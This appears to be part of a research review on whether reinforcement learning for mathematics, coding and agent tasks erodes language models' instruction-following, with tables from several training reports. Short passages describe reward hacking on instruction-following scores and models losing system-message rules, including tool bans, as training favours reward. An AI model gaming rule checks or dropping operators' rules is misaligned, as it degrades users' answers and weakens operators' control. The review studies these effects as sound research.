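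The low starting scores limit what this experiment can show. The models appear to be base models without instruction training. After SFT, all four scored about 8%, regardless of size. A model that ignores the rules may score about the same, since it will sometimes stay under a word limit or use a required word by accident. If so, three of the models had almost no obedience to lose at the start, and after SFT none of the four had any left for GRPO to reduce.

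The format reward seems to have prevented most of the 7-billion-parameter model's loss of obedience, although it checked only for reasoning tokens. Fu and colleagues suggest elsewhere in the paper that separating the reasoning from the answer helps a model obey. Alternatively, this run may have changed the model less, since its mathematics score also rose less. The format reward did not help either of the Math models.

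### Training or longer reasoning

Training for mathematics tends to make responses longer, and length alone can reduce obedience. Fu and colleagues showed this without changing any weights. They appended the word "Wait" each time DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was about to finish its reasoning, which made it continue. On primary-school problems, the partial score declined steadily as the number of forced continuations rose from two to eight.

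They also continued training the same model with reinforcement learning under four different limits on response length. Responses that exceeded the limit earned nothing.

| Length limit in training (tokens) | Strict | Partial | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.14 | 36.62 | 36.13 |
| 1,000 | 19.05 | 39.88 | 28.73 |
| 2,000 | 16.43 | 36.75 | 36.32 |
| 4,000 | 16.91 | 35.87 | 40.03 |
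| 8,000 | 14.29 | 34.13 | 39.82 |

All four runs used the same problems and rewarded only correct answers, yet obedience rose in the run with the shortest limit and fell in the run with the longest. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning for mathematics doesn't always weaken obedience. It is weaker evidence for the exact effect of length, because the strict scores of those two runs differ by only 20 prompts and each setting had one run. Short responses will also satisfy some word limits even if the model ignores them.

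The model may stop following the rules because so much text separates them from the answer. When Fu and colleagues repeated the rules at the end of the reasoning, Qwen3-32B's strict score rose from 43.81% to 59.29%, but its accuracy on the problems fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. The model could therefore obey many of the rules it had been breaking, much as the collapsed tool-calling model could still make calls in another format.

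### Little forgetting in short runs

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, started from models that already followed instructions and found much less damage. They trained four Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 instruct models (1 to 8 billion parameters) on either MMLU, a test of general knowledge, or Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. They measured the average change on five tasks outside the training data. One was based on IFEval, a widely used test whose prompts contain checkable instructions about length, format and keywords.

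With GRPO, the average on the other tasks changed by less than a point in all eight runs. On Countdown, for example, GRPO raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 60.4 points, and its average on the other tasks rose by 0.5. SFT on a larger model's answers raised Countdown accuracy by only 25.5 points and lowered the average on the other tasks by 36.4.

Chen and colleagues don't report the IFEval scores separately, and an average over five tasks can hide a loss on one of them. If the IFEval score had dropped by 4 points and nothing else had changed, the average would have fallen by only 0.8 points. A large loss of obedience would have visibly lowered the average unless gains on other tasks offset it.

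They attribute the difference to where the training text comes from. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from text it has just written, which already resembles its old behaviour, while SFT trains it to imitate text from elsewhere. Two of their checks support this. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most runs, and SFT caused little forgetting when the model generated fresh examples at the start of each pass through the data.

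Their simulations suggest that reinforcement learning also causes forgetting when the new behaviour is far from anything the model already does. This could help reconcile their results with MathIF, because a base model learning to reason at length has to change more than an instruct model learning a short puzzle. These runs covered the data only twice and used single replies, so they provide little evidence about agents trained over many turns.

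### System messages in Laguna

Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a severe loss of obedience in multi-turn training. Poolside trained two coding agents, with 225.8 and 33.4 billion parameters. The agents' system messages can forbid certain tools, prescribe an output format or assign a persona. According to the report, unless training explicitly teaches these rules, models tend to forget them during reinforcement learning. Over half of the agentic tasks then earn zero reward because the model breaks a rule before its code is evaluated.

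Poolside responded by changing the SFT data used before reinforcement learning. For each coding task, a generator wrote several system messages with requirements suited to it. Teacher models then produced trajectories that solved the task while meeting those requirements. A judge model split each system message into separate requirements and scored the trajectory on each one. Poolside checked the judge against human-annotated examples.

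To measure progress, Poolside added system messages of the same kind to SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents repair real software. It tracked the share of tasks solved separately from the share of requirements followed. The team varied the number of requirements, the teacher models and the strictness of filtering, and settled on simple templates for the requirements. It reports better results on the version with added requirements and a higher share of tasks solved, but gives no numbers for either. Poolside also doesn't report obedience before and after reinforcement learning, so the speed and size of the original loss are unknown.

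It's also unclear how breaking a system-message rule led to zero reward. Poolside describes a reward in which a program checks for malformed tool calls, stopping too early and time limits, and then runs the task's tests. None of these checks covers the system message. Perhaps an earlier version of the reward did, or perhaps some violations made the task itself fail.

If violations did earn zero, the rules were part of the reward, and any group containing both obedient successes and violations would have favoured obedience. The model could then keep breaking the rules mainly because nearly every trajectory in a group broke them, which is the lock-in from Dou's run. If the reward ignored the rules, the model would have truly forgotten them. Logging how often groups mixed obedient and disobedient trajectories would distinguish lock-in from forgetting.

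### Where training recipes put instruction-following

Developers of large models now often give instruction-following its own stage of reinforcement learning. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put this stage after reasoning and coding when training a model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token. They report its scores on IFEval and on IFBench, which tests 58 other kinds of checkable rules that are unlikely to appear in models' training data.

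| Latest stage completed | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 88.3 | 57.8 |
| Reasoning, then coding | 90.5 | 63.8 |
| Instruction-following | 94.5 | 77.8 |
| General agent | 96.2 | not reported |
| Coding agent | 95.7 | not reported |
| Search agent, then human preferences | 95.4 | 76.9 |

Obedience rose during the reasoning and coding stages, although neither rewarded it. This is the opposite of the MathIF result. One likely reason is that nine million SFT examples had already taught this model to reason at length and to follow instructions. The reasoning stage also penalized unnecessary length, but in the coding stage many responses exceeded a limit of 64,000 tokens. Long reasoning on one kind of task therefore doesn't have to damage obedience on another.

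The instruction-following stage used 14,000 single prompts with two to six rules each, and 13,000 conversations that averaged six turns. In some conversations, the user challenges a rule in the system message and the model must keep obeying it. The model earned a reward only if it met every requirement. Its score on Multi-Challenge, a test of longer conversations, rose from 31.1 to 55.8. Chang and colleagues found little loss on the other tests they monitored. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems fell by 1.2 points, less than one problem out of 30, and the score on a science test rose by 3.2.

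The next two stages are the most relevant to multi-turn agents. In the general-agent stage, the reward depended only on the final state of simulated servers, and IFEval scores rose by 1.4 points. In the coding-agent stage, the reward depended only on whether the tests passed, and scores fell by 0.5 points. IFEval has only about 500 prompts, so changes this small may be due to chance, but they rule out a large loss by the end of either stage.

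*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead puts instruction-following first among the reinforcement-learning stages, for two reasons. Instruction-following training can lower scores on ArenaHard, which measures how well people would like the answers, and later stages can raise them again. It also produces a model that can serve as a teacher in a later stage, where the main model learns to match the strongest earlier version in each subject.

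Yang and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model scored 83.1% on IFBench after the first stage and 82.9% at the end of training. Two of the later stages included some training related to instruction following. The second stage included structured output, and the teacher stage reused prompts from the instruction-following data. The other four covered human preferences, long documents, coding and software repair, but the final score was still almost the same. They don't report an IFBench score from before the first stage. The nearest comparison is Nemotron-3-Nano, which was trained from the same base model and scored 71.5%.

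Both orders ended with high scores, so the order may matter less than including the stage, though neither team ran the complete recipe in both orders. But Chang and colleagues found that their instruction-following stage produced larger gains when it started from the reasoning model than from the SFT model, perhaps because the model has to think through complicated rules before it answers.

In both recipes, training on human preferences was a greater threat to obedience than agent training. When Yang and colleagues included answers without prior reasoning in this stage, obedience dropped so much that they could not fully recover the earlier gains, so they trained only on answers with reasoning. Chang and colleagues' model became less obedient with two of the prompt sets they tried, one of which they had not yet filtered. They report that their reward model could not reliably detect whether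 an answer met complex requirements. This kind of reward may be higher for pleasant answers that break a rule, whereas the result of a test on finished code usually doesn't depend on whether the rule was followed.

### The cost of rewarding the rules

Rewarding a model for following a rule can preserve that behavior, but a higher instruction-following score doesn't guarantee better answers. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) compared the quality of models' answers with and without added rules. All the models answered well without the rules, but quality fell when the rules were added, most of all in the models that obeyed best. IFBench can't detect this decline because it measures only whether a response satisfies the rules. Some of the gains from the two recipes may therefore have lowered answer quality, and the harm to ArenaHard performance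 that Yang and colleagues describe fits this pattern.

Rewarding a model for both following rules and solving the task may limit the damage. In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) used GRPO on prompts with up to five rules, mixed with about 6,400 mathematics and science problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B improved from 61.7% to 71.7% on IFEval, and its average on six reasoning and knowledge tests stayed at 52.0%. Its accuracy on the hardest mathematics fell slightly, for example from 38.7% to 36.0% on the 2025 AIME problems.

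The same model also improved on rules that did not appear in the training data, rising from 55.2% to 60.7% on ComplexBench. This gain was about half as large as the gain on IFEval, but it suggests that a team needn't reward every rule it cares about.

### Missing measurements within a run

Scores taken only at the end of a training stage can miss a temporary loss of instruction-following. Running IFEval or IFBench on many checkpoints from one multi-turn run would be the best check, but published tests of this kind seem rare.

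*Agentic-OPD* (2026) tested 100 checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter search agent, one for every five steps of GRPO on HotpotQA. It measured which questions each checkpoint could answer, but not whether the agent still obeyed other instructions. The final checkpoint solved 2,808 tasks, while 4,553 tasks (62% more) were each solved by at least three checkpoints. A final score can therefore hide large changes in what a model can do.

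The 62% probably overstates how much the agent forgot. If every checkpoint had an independent 5% chance of solving a task, there would be an 88% chance that at least three of the 100 solved it, even though the agent had never really learned it. An obedience test on the same checkpoints would have the same problem, so it should measure sustained declines instead of counting every rule the agent once followed.

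### Two kinds of loss

The gradual loss in MathIF seems different from the format collapses in the earlier cases. In Dou's run, the mean reward fell to its minimum as the format broke down. In MathIF, the 7-billion-parameter model's strict score fell by about a third while its accuracy on mathematics doubled, so the run was a success as measured by reward. Neither the reward nor the format-validity rate would have revealed the loss, so a team that cares about other rules has to test them separately.

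A simple calculation suggests what to expect when a rule appears in the training prompts but not in the reward. This is an inference, and none of these studies tested it directly. As in the abstention study by Che and colleagues, let an adjustable score $v$ set the probability of obeying, $c=\sigma(v)$. If its average reward is $R_1$ when it obeys and $R_0$ when it doesn't, the expected reward $J$ changes with $v$ as

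$$\frac{dJ}{dv}=c\,(1-c)\,(R_1-R_0)$$

If obeying an instruction does not affect the reward, training does not change $c$ on average. Obedience can still drift, because updates made for other reasons alter the same weights. This might happen to a coding agent told to write its comments in French. Obeying a rule such as "run the tests before you finish" probably helps the agent succeed, so training should strengthen obedience to it even without a separate reward. Obeying a ban on a useful tool makes success less likely, so training should weaken obedience to the ban.

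The factor $c(1-c)$ is small while the model almost always obeys, so a rule that lowers reward when followed, like a near-certain tag, could seem safe for much of a run and then disappear quickly. Something like this may have happened in Sahoo and Shenk's legal model, where the reward ignored the answer line and the line was mostly missing by the end of training. A rule outside the reward can therefore disappear almost completely, and the speed of the loss alone doesn't distinguish the two phenomena.

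The calculation doesn't apply to rules that never appear during training. The mathematics problems used for training in the MathIF experiments didn't include the test's rules, so the reward could not favour breaking them. Any loss of obedience there must have been a side effect of other changes, such as longer reasoning. To separate these effects, researchers could train an agent on prompts that include a rule that helps with the task, one that makes no difference and one that hinders it. They would not reward obedience to any of these rules, and would keep a fourth rule for testing only. If the calculation is right, obedience to the hindering rule should decline first. A similar decline for the fourth rule would suggest a side effect of training.
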